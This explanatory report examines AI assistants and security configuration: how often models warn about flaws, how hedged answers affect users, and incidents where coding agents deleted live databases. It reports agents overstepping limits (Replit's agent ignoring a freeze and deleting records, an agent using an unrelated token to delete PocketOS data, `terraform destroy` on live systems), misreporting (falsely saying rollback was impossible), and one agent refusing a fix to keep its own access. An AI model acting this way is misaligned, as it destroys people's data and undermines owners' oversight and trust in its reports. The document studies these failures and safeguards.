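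Hou and colleagues didn't find out who or what wrote the settings. They blame insecure defaults for much of the exposure, so their numbers are better evidence about the software people installed than about AI advice. They also wrongly count TLS 1.2 as deprecated, which overstates the problem among services that did use encryption.

### A check that takes minutes

An outside test can judge much of a TLS set-up, because every visitor can see how the server negotiates encryption and the right settings depend much less on the owner's intentions than they do for a database. An SSL Labs report, such as the *SSL Report* (2026) for one website, grades a site overall and rates its certificate, protocol support, key exchange and cipher strength.

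SSL Labs tries each protocol version in turn, so it can find old versions that a server still allows but rarely uses. *Operationalising Post-Quantum TLS* claims that such scanners miss these versions, which is wrong for SSL Labs.

Krombholz and colleagues interviewed seven professional auditors, and all of them used the SSL Labs test for public sites. Three said that companies don't make full use of such online resources. An assistant could easily prompt people to do so:

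> Your site should now load over HTTPS. Could you enter its address at SSL Labs and paste any warnings here? If they include an incomplete certificate chain, I can fix that.

A non-expert can do this without understanding cipher suites. The test also examines the running server, so it catches mistakes in files the assistant never saw.

An assistant can use a maintained generator to produce the configuration file instead of writing it from memory. Mozilla's *SSL Configuration Generator* takes the server software, its version and the OpenSSL version as input, and recommends its "Intermediate" profile for almost all systems. The assistant should supply the command that shows which OpenSSL version nginx uses (`nginx -V`), because it may differ from the copy installed on the system.

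Generated files also go out of date. A Mozilla sample from April 2025 follows version 5.7 of the guidelines. Later guidelines added the quantum-resistant method and removed the profile for very old browsers, as zandoodle (2026) points out in *TLS defaults are outdated including missing X25519MLKEM768*. But the sample's first line gives its date and guideline version, so anyone who opens it later can see how old it is. Assistants could put the same information in every configuration they write.

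The guidelines have also moved to a community project outside Mozilla. Mozilla's *Security/Server Side TLS* page, which older tutorials cite, now only directs readers there.

### What a good grade leaves out

One student in the Krombholz experiment earned an A− with a self-signed certificate issued to "raspberrypi", even though browsers would have warned visitors away from the site. The researchers' grade combined scores for protocols, key exchange and ciphers, but did not account for whether a browser would trust the certificate.

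A test of one address can also miss problems with other sites on the same server. Nearly a third of the GitHub files that defined several sites had TLS settings that were inconsistent between those sites. If a service such as Cloudflare sits in front of the server, the test grades only the connection between the visitor and that service. In Cloudflare's "Flexible" mode, the connection from Cloudflare to the server is unencrypted, but the visitor's browser still shows the site as secure.

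The test also doesn't show whether anything will renew the certificate, or whether other users of the machine can read the private key. Two students protected their keys with weak passphrases, "abc123" and "pass".

The standards used in tests also change, sometimes for purposes that differ from the user's. How's My SSL?'s *TLS 1.3, 1.2, and post-quantum ranking changes* (2026) announces that the site's test will rate TLS 1.2 connections as "Bad" from 14 December 2026. The test checks browsers and other programs that connect to servers, so the rating is not an instruction to website owners. A website owner who turned off TLS 1.2 because of the rating would lock out visitors whose software can't use TLS 1.3.

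Above all, a TLS test doesn't check who may use the service behind the encryption. Hou and colleagues sent requests to 384 of the exposed servers running Ollama, a program for hosting AI models, and 309 responded without asking for a login. Behind a web server configured with the file above, such a server could get an A on the test and still accept requests from anyone.

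## How often assistants warn unasked, and which warnings people act on

An outside test such as SSL Labs helps only people who think to run it. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studied real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 in which the model wrote code, and found that users asked few questions about its security. A non-expert will therefore often hear about a risky setting only if the assistant raises it.

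### Stray characters and a missing certificate check

A programmer on the forum Stack Overflow wanted to know why a script put the characters %0A at the end of every web address it saved. The script fetched each page like this:

```
response = requests.get(a, timeout=(2, 5), verify=False)
```

A script had read in a line break, encoded as `%0A`, along with each address, and one extra command removes it. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all explained the line break, but none mentioned that the script also set `verify=False`. That setting turns off the check of the other server's certificate, so an impostor could read or alter the traffic.

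Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, gave those three models 300 such questions. Each contained Python or JavaScript code that a scanner had flagged as insecure, and none mentioned security. Forum readers had pointed out a security problem in half of the questions. In the other half, where nobody had, the researchers renamed variables and restructured the code so that the models couldn't just recall it. Three of the researchers read all 900 answers and counted those that warned about the flaw.

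| | Llama 3 | Claude 3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum readers had raised security (150 questions) | 28% | 22% | 40% |
| Nobody had, and the code was disguised (150 questions) | 13% | 12% | 17% |

Overall, 22% of the answers contained a warning. The researchers attribute the gap between the rows to training data, since the models had probably seen the first set of questions along with the readers' objections. The gap may also exist because the flaws that forum readers notice are easier to spot.

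The models flagged exposed passwords and other secrets most often, in about 30% of cases. They almost never flagged file paths that could lead outside the intended folder, which was the mistake most of the assisted programmers made in the Stanford experiment.

Sajadi and colleagues took 50 questions that had produced no warning from any model and added "Address security vulnerabilities" to each. GPT-4 then warned about 19 of the 25 flaws in the first set, so it could evidently recognise most of those when prompted, but it warned about only 6 of the 25 in the disguised code. When the researchers instead pasted in a scanner's description of each flaw, GPT-4 dealt with 24 in the first set and 20 in the disguised code. An assistant's maker could get much of this benefit by running a scanner in the background, with no effort from the user. However, in four of the 50 answers, GPT-4 addressed the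 security problem but not the user's question.

These flaws were in code that the user supplied, but assistants don't seem to warn much more often about code they write themselves. In *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, most of the insecure scripts came without a warning. *Security of LLM-generated Code* notes that models can find flaws in code they have just written but don't check for them before handing it over.

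### Whether newer models speak up more

Nobody seems to have repeated the forum test with 2026 models. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found that, in every model family it followed, the newest version produced more code that both worked and was secure than the first version did. That reduces the need for warnings about the assistant's own code, but it doesn't show whether the model would warn about `verify=False` in someone else's code.

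The closest recent evidence comes from *SEAM* (2026), which tested computer-use agents on tasks where a step could harm a person, for example because of a pregnancy or an allergy. More reasoning made agents less likely to take the harmful step, with the rate for one model falling from 81% of runs to 54%. But when agents did take it, they failed to mention the risk at least 83% of the time in all eight set-ups tested. If the same pattern holds for security settings, which is very uncertain, better models will make fewer dangerous changes without becoming much better at warning about the ones they still make.

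### When people ask about security directly

When people ask about security, the quality of the answer matters more than whether the assistant volunteers a warning. Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained*, collected questions such as "Are public Wi-Fi networks safe?" from the help pages of government agencies, banks and security companies. Five security researchers spent six months grading GPT-4's answers to 900 of them. They rated 73% of the answers fully accurate and 68% thorough. Only 415 answers (46%) were accurate, thorough, relevant and direct.

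Answers were worst for "How do I" questions, which are the closest to asking for a configuration. GPT-4 was fully accurate on 69% of them and thorough on 57%.

The researchers then put the questions GPT-4 had handled badly to Gemini and Llama 3, and found the same kinds of error in all three models:

| Kind of error | Times recorded | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slow or patronising opening | 260 | Praising the question, or defining a product the user has just named |
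| Wrong or incomplete menu steps | 169 | Sending Safari users to a "Preferences" item that no longer exists |
| Outdated password advice | 65 | Telling people to change passwords regularly |
| Missing threats | 34 | Suggesting a backup before removing malware, which may copy the malware |
| Overselling a product | 19 | Recommending a VPN as protection against phishing |
| Too much faith in HTTPS | 15 | Treating the lock icon as proof that a site is honest |

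The menu errors matter because, as at Waterloo, a renamed menu can make people distrust sound security advice.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and GPT 5.5's strong results in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* suggest that the rates are out of date for the best models. An assistant can also look up a current menu if it has web access and uses it.

### What happens when the assistant sounds unsure

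In everyday conversations, people often don't respond to security remarks. Sajadi and colleagues also examined 3,794 ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared publicly in 2023. ChatGPT brought up security unprompted in 69 of them, usually in broad terms such as a reminder to keep privacy and security in mind. The user took up the subject in 14 of those 69. Others may have acted on the remark without saying so, and people who share conversations publicly aren't typical users.

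Experiments give a better idea of which words make a difference. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 people answer eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from an AI search engine, four of them right and four wrong. For some participants, half of the AI's answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", while others saw an impersonal version, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges carried no information about which answers were wrong.

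| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers, no hedging | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI answers, half with "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | – | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedge made a statistically significant difference. It made people more careful, and participants reported doing their own web search more often when an answer included it (34% versus 23%). But when a wrong answer began with "I'm not sure", people still got the question wrong 48% of the time. The group with no AI did at least as well as any other, although that is weak evidence about real assistants, which are right much more than half the time.

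Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people how likely various AI answers were to be right. The researchers measured how well people could tell good answers from bad ones:

$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{more confidence in a random right answer than in a random wrong one})$$

People reading the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59, where guessing would score 0.5. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

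Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The phrase "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, and "I am sure" raised it. When the researchers kept only the cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were noticeably better at judging the answers.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues went along with the AI 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, against 39% for the AI on the same questions. The researchers had chosen topics that most participants knew little about. People can know that an answer is doubtful without having a better one, which was also the Waterloo participants' problem.

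A numerical score seems to have even less effect. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) ran an experiment much like the one on "I'm not sure", with 192 people and the AI's uncertainty shown as a percentage bar. Participants who saw the bar agreed with the AI 66% of the time and were accurate 62% of the time, compared with 67% and 66% for those who saw no score. Neither difference was significant. The bar did make participants slightly less sure of their own answers.

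More detailed displays made some things worse. Highlighting the individual words where the model's confidence was low raised agreement to 73% without improving accuracy. Showing a score for each step of the argument cut web searches from 34% of questions to 25%, perhaps because people felt the checking was already done.

### Getting used to warnings

Each of these experiments took place in a single sitting. A phrase that makes people stop and think in the first few answers they read may have no effect after they have read hundreds.

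Older research on computer warnings gives good reason to expect that people will heed an assistant's warnings less as they are repeated. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's responses to the same warnings over a five-day working week. Attention dropped with repetition and recovered only partly between days. In a separate three-week field experiment, people heeded warnings about phone apps' permissions less over time, but the decline was much slower among people whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

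A warning about a particular port or folder reads differently each time and appears only when there is something to warn about, unlike a sentence that an assistant repeats under every answer. It is unknown whether these differences are enough to keep people reading the warnings, because nobody seems to have followed users of AI assistants for long enough.

### Three warnings for one open port

Take the SSH rule from the first section, which lets the whole internet reach a server's login. An assistant could add any of these:

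> **A.** AI can make mistakes. Please review security settings before using them.

> **B.** I'm 70% confident that this rule is secure.

> **C.** This rule lets anyone on the internet try to log in to your server. You can check this by connecting your laptop to your phone's hotspot and logging in again. If the server still responds, strangers can reach it too. I can limit the rule to your home IP address.

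A disclaimer that is true of every answer can't help anyone pick out the dangerous one. If 10 rules in 100 are dangerous and all 100 carry the disclaimer, a rule with the disclaimer still has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that such notices are everywhere and that people accept wrong answers anyway, though they also cite an experiment in which disclaimers about a model's limits did reduce excessive trust. The Waterloo chatbot's reminder to review settings regularly was a similar notice and had no visible effect.

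Text B is better in principle because the number can vary with the risk. But the percentage bar had no measurable effect on people's decisions, and the number may be unreliable. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that a model's stated confidence reflects how firmly it has settled on an answer more than whether the answer is right. Giving a probability is also odd here, because the assistant is sure what the rule does but not what the owner wants, and "70%" doesn't show that.

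Text C has the best indirect support. Most Waterloo participants rejected the advice to leave a drive unencrypted, a case in which they could easily picture the consequence. Text C also states a consequence plainly, and it offers an alternative, which people who doubted an AI's answer in the experiments mostly lacked.

The hotspot test probably matters most because it gives the user feedback about security. With the narrow rule, a login from the hotspot would time out. Feedback of this kind made Jones and colleagues' students warier of a bad adviser. A link to AWS's documentation would be a weaker substitute. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust even when they barely support the claim.

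With C, a user might forget to switch networks, or might see the successful login and feel reassured, so the text has to say which result is bad. A mistaken warning of this type would also be more persuasive than a mistaken disclaimer. The assistant has to detect the risk before it can warn anyone, which the 2024 models usually failed to do. No experiment has compared the three texts on real security settings, so the ranking is only a reasonable guess.

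### What developers ask of their models

The main developers' written rules already point towards something like text C. OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in its Model Spec. The 2025 version asks them to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, and to take more care when a mistake could do serious harm. They should normally express uncertainty in ordinary language, and give percentages only if the user asks or if percentages are expected in the field. OpenAI also wants models to volunteer important information unless other considerations outweigh doing so.

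Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude similarly asks the model to share relevant information by default, be open about how confident it is, and pay attention to goals and standards the user hasn't stated. A person who asks about stray characters presumably also wants a secure connection, so a model that followed the constitution would mention `verify=False`. The constitution also treats needless caveats as a fault, which is a reason against text A.

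Microsoft suggests more concrete wording to designers of AI products, including "I'm not sure, but it seems…" and "I am 60% confident that…". An experiment supports the first, but the results with the percentage bar make the second look doubtful. Microsoft sensibly adds that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, and tells designers to test them on their own users.

None of these documents specifies how serious a side issue must be before a model should interrupt an answer to mention it. They also describe intended behavior, and the forum test can't show how well current models follow the 2025 Model Spec or the 2026 constitution, because Claude 3 and GPT-4 came out before both.

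### Do warnings just shift the blame?

A company that puts a warning under every answer can always cite it later if an answer turns out to be wrong. One of Kim and colleagues' participants thought the AI expressed uncertainty "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong". Similarly, when Lovable customers' databases turned out to be open, the company could point to the responsibility those customers had accepted.

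Warnings also make answers longer, and Prakash and colleagues worry that people stop reading before they reach the part that matters. Their 260 slow openings suggest that assistants already waste many words. Since longer explanations made people more confident without improving their judgment, a long list of caveats might even make a bad answer look more thorough.

Both complaints are valid for text A but much weaker for text C, which is under 60 words and appears only beside a setting that needs a warning. A warning can fairly make users responsible for a decision only if they are able to make it. Telling a non-expert to "review security settings" gives them that responsibility without helping them decide.

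As the objection shows, a warning is often second best. If the assistant can find out the user's IP address, it should write a rule that allows only that address and replace the warning about strangers with one sentence on what to do if the address changes. If the right setting depends on what the user wants, asking is usually better than warning. The assistant should then warn only about risks that remain after it has done what it can, such as when the user needs to log in from anywhere. Users who see only those warnings have more reason to read them.

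## Agents that change live systems, and when to insist on a check

A warning helps only if someone sees it before the change takes effect. Chatbot users always have that chance because they have to copy the command and run it themselves, and some read it first. An agent runs the command itself and moves on, often within seconds.

The lost pause matters more when a change cannot be reversed. People can close an open port in a moment, but a deleted database may be gone for good. Most of the well-documented agent failures are deletions, probably because owners notice them at once. An open port is easy to miss, whether an agent or a person left it open, so the public record may understate that kind of harm.

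### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent. He declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his approval. By SaaStr's own account, he gave this warning eleven times in capital letters. When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands anyway and deleted the records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

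The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore an earlier version. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself, and The Stack quotes the Replit documentation that described the rollback feature. A user who believed the agent might have given up on data that still existed. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but the same model that was wrong about the rollback generated this explanation after the event, so it is poor evidence of the cause.

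The app used one database for both testing and live data, which SaaStr says it had never suspected. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable. Replit began giving apps separate test and live databases and keeping the agent out of the live one by default. It also announced a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. SaaStr welcomed this but objected that users still couldn't enforce a freeze. Lemkin's eleven warnings depended on the model following them, whereas blocking the agent's access to a database works even if the model ignores instructions.

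### A cleanup that removed the live system

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev, the founder of the online school DataTalks.Club, describes how he lost the school's course platform on 26 February 2026 while moving a different website to AWS with Claude Code. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* notes that he knows Terraform well enough to teach it.

Claude had advised him to keep the two projects separate. He overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. What followed depended on Terraform's state file, which lists the systems that Terraform has created:

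1. Grigorev had a new computer and had left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore found an empty list and started to build everything again.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it, but some duplicates already existed. He asked the agent to delete only those.
3. Meanwhile he copied the old state file across, so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent put the old file in place of the new one, which he didn't notice.
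4. The agent reported that it couldn't finish the cleanup its first way and would run `terraform destroy`, which it described as "cleaner and simpler". He let it go ahead.

The command deletes everything on the list, and the list now described the live platform. Running it deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups.

Grigorev paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS found a backup that he couldn't see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, tests daily that he can restore one, reads every plan, and runs destructive commands himself.

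He did have a chance to stop the agent, because it announced the command and gave a reason. But the reason sounded sensible, and the announcement left out the one fact that mattered, which was what the list contained. Terraform can show what a command would delete before deleting it, so the agent could have written this:

> This command would delete your live course database, which holds 1.9 million answers. You asked me to remove only tonight's duplicates, so I haven't run it.

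### A token in an unrelated file

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using a coding agent (Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6) for a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane recounts that a login problem interrupted the task and that the agent tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, or virtual disk.

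To do so, it needed a token, a secret that identifies a program to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed deletions at Railway, which hosted the data. Nine seconds later, the live database and its backups were gone.

The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records and emails.

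Crane wrote his account before he knew whether the recovery would succeed. Railway did recover the database, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote on the company's behalf. Railway keeps separate backups for disasters, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. But a Railway employee told another customer, who lost a volume on 13 April, that deletion through the company's programming interface was immediate and permanent, in a forum thread titled *Postgress volume lost*.

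Crane complains that Railway offered no way to limit a token's access. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the easiest route through the menus produced one with more access than the work required. For a non-expert, the two situations are nearly the same, because someone who doesn't know that narrower tokens exist won't look for one.

Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its programming interface, which agents use, did not. Railway added the same delay to the interface within about a week (Railway, 2026). Abdelwahab describes the principle as making "the destructive thing slow" and "the recoverable thing fast".

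### How common such incidents are

Nobody knows what share of agent tasks cause serious damage, because nobody counts the tasks that go well. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents. It lists 13 without an attacker for 2025 and 77 for January to October 2026, though the use of agents was also growing fast. In 25 of the 199, the agent acted on the wrong target, as happened at DataTalks.Club. In another 27, it took a high-impact action without the confirmation or limit that a human process would have required.

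*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) holds 487 records and separates real losses from attacks that researchers only showed to be possible. A raw count of "AI agent incidents" may mix the two.

Large companies have similar trouble. The Standard relays a Financial Times report that AWS engineers let the company's own agent, Kiro, make changes in December 2025, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a service for 13 hours. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls and "not AI", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Both explanations can be true, because an agent's permissions limit how much damage a bad decision can do. Those permissions are also a configuration, so non-experts would have to write a least-privilege policy for the agent themselves before they could safely ask it to write one for anything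 else.

The owners in all three detailed cases got their data back, but people may be more willing to publish stories that end well. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a case where months of work on a finished season were apparently lost for good.

### What people do with approval prompts

One remedy is to make the agent ask before each command, as Claude Code did by default until August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company changed the default because users approved 97% of the prompts. That was up from 93% in a March post by Anthropic, quoted in Flowhat (2026).

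A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 99 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfectly attentive user approves 99% of them. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent, and partway through each session replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

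Auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, an automatic check that allows or blocks each command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and someone whose customer database is at stake might read more carefully. But the testers were professionals looking at commands chosen to be clearly dangerous, and a non-expert would face subtler ones.

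A destructive command can look harmless. The AI Incident Database describes a case from July 2026 in which a self-described vibe coder let Claude Opus 5 work on a live Supabase database. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command from the database management tool Prisma, and all 22 tables disappeared. Prisma makes the comparison in a scratch "shadow" database, which it empties at the start of every run without asking, and the agent had entered the live database's address as the shadow database's. A non-expert shown this command would very likely have approved it, because its name suggests a harmless comparison. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) announces that Prisma 8 removes the shadow database, which will protect people far better than the old warning in the documentation.

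A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips approval prompts. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had turned off approvals because the interruptions slowed them down. Two of their agents then deleted tables in live systems. These were scratch tables that the developers meant to rebuild, so no harm followed, but nothing in the set-up would have distinguished them from important ones.

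Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm.

Unlike a policy scanner, a classifier can also check a command against the user's request, so it can catch permissions broader than the user asked for. In one of Anthropic's examples, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account, and the classifier blocked the command.

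People seem to engage more with larger questions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work. Many of those rejections probably concern taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its testers missed six out of seven dangerous commands, so that advice makes most sense when users review a short plan that lists what will be deleted, rather than another prompt in a long series.

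### A guided check for people without training

OpenClaw is an agent that runs on a person's own computer and can read files, run commands and control the browser. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) presents an add-on for it called Aegis4All. When a user types "safe check", the agent inspects its own set-up, scores it out of 100 and lists what to fix. Two other commands add safety rules to the agent's instructions and show step-by-step guides.

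The researchers tried the tool on ten people with no background in computing. All ten completed the scan and fixed at least one problem, and six fixed everything. The average score rose from 67.75 to 83.30. The study had no control group, and the tool graded its own repairs, so the gain shows that people could follow its advice but not that their computers were much harder to attack.

Understanding the guides seems to have mattered most. Six of the seven participants who reported a basic understanding fixed everything, compared with none of the three who found the guides confusing. A split this clear would occur by chance about one time in 30. However, participants reported their understanding after the task, and those who had just failed to finish might have been more inclined to call the guides confusing.

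Their confidence in configuring the agent rose from 2.4 to 2.9 out of 5 but was still the lowest of the eight attitudes measured. Their rating of how well they understood the risks fell from 3.8 to 3.6. Some said they had thought they understood the subject until they tried it. A small drop may be an improvement for people who tend to be overconfident.

Aegis4All also divides its fixes into those the agent makes itself and those it only advises the user to make, such as switching to prepaid billing. The agent refuses to move itself to an account without administrator rights, because the move would cut off its connection to the user. The reason is sensible, but the refusal leaves this least-privilege fix to the user, who is least able to make it, even though it would limit the damage from any later mistake.

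The add-on's safety rules have the same weakness as Lemkin's warnings because both are text that the model reads. PocketOS had rules against destructive commands too.

### When a check is worth its cost

Asking for a check every time wears people out, and never asking leaves the worst errors uncaught. A simple calculation can separate the cases. Let *p* be the chance of a serious error, *L* the loss it would cause, *d* the share of such errors that the check catches, and *c* the cost of the check, including the delay. The expected costs are

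$$\text{without the check: } pL \qquad\qquad \text{with the check: } c + p(1-d)L$$

The second is smaller when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Suppose an agent is about to change the access rules of a customer database. The chance of a serious error is 5%, a review would catch 80% of such errors, an error would cost $20,000, and the review costs $200. (These numbers are invented.) The review saves an expected 0.05 × 0.8 × $20,000 = $800, so the agent should insist on it. On a throwaway test machine, where an error would cost $100, the review saves an expected $4, so the agent should proceed without it. At these rates, a $200 review pays for itself once the possible loss exceeds $5,000.

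| Change (p = 5%, d = 0.8) | Loss | Cost of check | Expected saving | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database | $20,000 | $200 | $800 | Yes |
| Test machine | $100 | $200 | $4 | No |
| Test machine, automatic check | $100 | $0.10 | $4 | Yes |
| Customer database, deletion with a 48-hour undo | $1,000 | $200 | $40 | No |

As the third row shows, the rule applies to a particular check rather than to checking in general. An automatic test that takes almost no time or effort is worth running nearly everywhere.

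The last row shows why Railway's delay is so valuable. If the owner can restore the data, an error causes a few hours' disruption instead of destroying the business, and the agent no longer has to interrupt anyone. But the delay helps only with deletions. If the agent makes the table readable to strangers, restoring the old rule doesn't retrieve the copies they took, so the loss is still $20,000 and the check is worth making.

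The rule also explains why approval prompts fail. A click costs perhaps $1 of attention, and with *d* at 13.6%, a prompt before the risky change to the customer database would save an expected $136. But most commands are far safer. If the chance of a serious error is one in 10,000, the same prompt saves an expected 27 cents, which is less than the click costs. Each needless prompt also lowers *d* for the next one. An agent that applies the rule separately to every command will therefore ask too often unless it counts this drop in *d* as part of the cost.

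Two of the inputs are hard to estimate. A non-expert can't estimate *p*, and an assistant's own estimate may be poor. The agent can often estimate *L* better, because it can see whether a database is live, how many rows it holds and whether a separate backup exists. The rule also treats a 5% chance of losing $20,000 as equal to losing $1,000 for certain. A small firm that would be bankrupted by losing $20,000 should check even when the risk is well below the level at which the rule calls for it.

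### From recommending a test to refusing to deploy

Once a check is worth its cost, the agent can press for it more or less firmly. Take an online shop whose owner has asked the agent to publish a change to the rules on its orders table:

| What the agent does | What the owner sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a test | "Before you publish, try to read the orders without logging in." | The owner may skip it or not know how |
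| Runs the test and shows the result | "I tried this as a stranger and could read 412 orders, with addresses." | The owner may publish anyway |
| Declines to publish until the test passes | "I won't publish this while strangers can read the orders. Shall I fix the rule?" | A faulty test blocks a good change |

The first is the weakest. Claude recommended separate setups to Grigorev, who understood the advice but turned it down. A non-expert often couldn't carry out the test anyway.

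An agent should normally run the test itself, because it already has the access it needs and the user only has to read the result. The OpenClaw study gives some support for this, since everyone managed the scan but people got stuck on what to do next. The agent should also offer the repair along with the result.

An agent should refuse to publish a change when it could cause a large, irreversible loss. The refusal should depend on a specific test with an obvious meaning, such as whether a stranger can read the shop's orders. If the agent refused to publish until a scanner reported no findings, a missing log would be enough to delay the shop, and the owner would soon look for a way to bypass the check.

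A refusal can still leave the user a way to proceed. Anthropic's classifier never approves some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, but the user can leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Running it by hand restores, for a non-expert, the pause that the agent had removed. The check must also be out of the agent's reach. Crane asks for hosting services to enforce a confirmation that an agent cannot complete itself, such as a text message to the owner. This would have stopped the deletion at PocketOS, which the rules in the agent's instructions failed to prevent.

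Nobody seems to have compared these levels of insistence in an experiment, so it isn't known how many people would override a failed test or switch to a less demanding tool.

### Whose risk it is

There is a good case for letting users decide whether to have a check. They know what their project is worth to them, and an adult may reasonably put a hobby site online without a review. An agent that blocks them is being paternalistic, and it may be wrong about the danger too. People who find heavy-handed checks tiresome also turn off all the checks, including the useful ones.

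The argument weakens when the loss falls on other people. Crane's rental firms had no say in which tokens he stored, and their customers had probably never heard of PocketOS. Grigorev accepted a risk to save up to $10 a month, but much of what he nearly lost was his students' work. Neither man meant to put other people's data at risk, which is usual when the person taking the risk can't see it.

The rule can take this into account by splitting the loss:

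$$L = L_{\text{owner}} + L_{\text{others}}$$

The owner may accept the risk of their own losses but not of other people's. An agent should therefore still insist on a check when *p* × *d* × *L*<sub>others</sub> is greater than *c*, even if the owner declines it. If $15,000 of the $20,000 loss would fall on customers, the check saves them an expected $600 and costs $200. On a personal site that holds nobody else's data, the expected saving to others is zero, and the agent should accept the owner's decision.

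A shop that collects addresses has a duty to the people who live at them, as European data protection law already recognizes, so it is reasonable for the owner to pay the $200 even though the benefit goes to others. The agent may not know whose data it is handling, which is a stronger objection than the cost. It can look for tables with names like "customers" or "bookings". If the names don't settle the matter, it can ask the owner whether the database holds information about anyone else, which a non-expert can answer.

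## How to measure whether an assistant's caution is calibrated

An agent can judge whether a check is worth doing only if it can estimate the chance of an error reasonably well. Researchers can measure this by giving it many requests, recording how confident it is that each configuration is safe, and then testing which ones are.

Suppose 100 people ask for settings, and 20 of the resulting configurations are dangerous. Assistant A treats every request alike, saying that the configuration is 80% likely to be safe and adding a warning. Assistant B tries to tell the requests apart. (All these numbers are invented.)

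| | Requests | Stated chance of being safe | Actually safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, always warns | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| B, no warning | 76 | 95% | 72 |
| B, warning | 24 | 33% | 8 |

### Three ways to score confidence

Expected calibration error puts answers with similar stated confidence into groups, or bins, and averages the gap between the confidence and the share that turned out to be safe:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share safe}_b - \text{mean confidence}_b\bigr|$$

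Here bin *b* holds *n<sub>b</sub>* of the *N* answers. A's error is 0 and B's is about 0.003, so both look nearly perfect, although only B distinguishes between configurations. Real models can behave like A. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that for some models, all confidence scores fell into a single bin.

The Brier score avoids this problem by comparing each stated probability *p<sub>i</sub>* with the outcome *y<sub>i</sub>*, which is 1 for a safe configuration and 0 for a dangerous one:

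$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

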